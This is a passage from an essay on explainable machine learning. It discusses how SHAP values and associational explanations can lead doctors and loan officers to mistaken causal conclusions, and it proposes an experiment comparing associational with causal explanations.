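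A plot of many SHAP values can also mislead a careful reader. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor with a 43-year-old patient whose SHAP value for age is −0.22. She looks at similar patients, sees that the values rise with age, and concludes that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. That is correct if the model just adds up a separate contribution from each feature. In other models, changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other features, so the predicted risk could fall.

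Some medical writers are careful to distinguish association from cause. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of research on a severe gallbladder disease, discusses a study in which SHAP highlighted low potassium or sodium. In the study, 87.7% of patients with the disease had this, compared with 48.1% of those without it. The review calls it a "model-associated predictor" and not a risk factor that AI had "discovered", because the severity of the illness or its treatment might account for the difference. It's unclear whether this wording would stop a busy surgeon from treating low potassium or sodium as a cause.

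Few studies have tested what doctors infer from explanations. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found that no study using SHAP, LIME or similar methods had comprehensively validated its explanations with clinicians. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* examines which types of explanation clinicians value, not what they infer from them. The ten doctors valued the cholesterol statement, although its wording is easy to misinterpret.

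### Would an associational explanation be safer?

Reporting only associations, for instance that card holders repay more often, may not prevent these mistakes. The prediction group in Tešić and Hahn's second experiment knew only that a system used certain features to predict salary, but its members were still more willing than the control group to recommend acting on those features. Outside AI, *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* reports the effect named in its title and warns that writers who suggest why a correlation exists may unintentionally lead readers to a causal conclusion. An associational explanation that adds a plausible reason, such as that card holders are good at managing money, could have the same effect.

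None of these experiments directly compared an associational explanation with a causal explanation of the same model. Researchers could do this with the lender whose card has no effect on repayment. They could tell some people that card holders repay more often, and others that changing the card entry raises the model's score by 24 points. Everyone would then answer the same questions:

- Do card holders get higher scores?
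- Would changing the card entry raise an applicant's score?
- Do card holders repay more often?
- Would giving someone a card make her more likely to repay?

The researchers would know the right answers because they had made up the lender. Participants should also be able to answer "cannot tell", since neither explanation is enough to answer the last question. Loan officers would be worth including as well as applicants, because a loan officer who misreads the explanation could give the same bad advice to hundreds of people.
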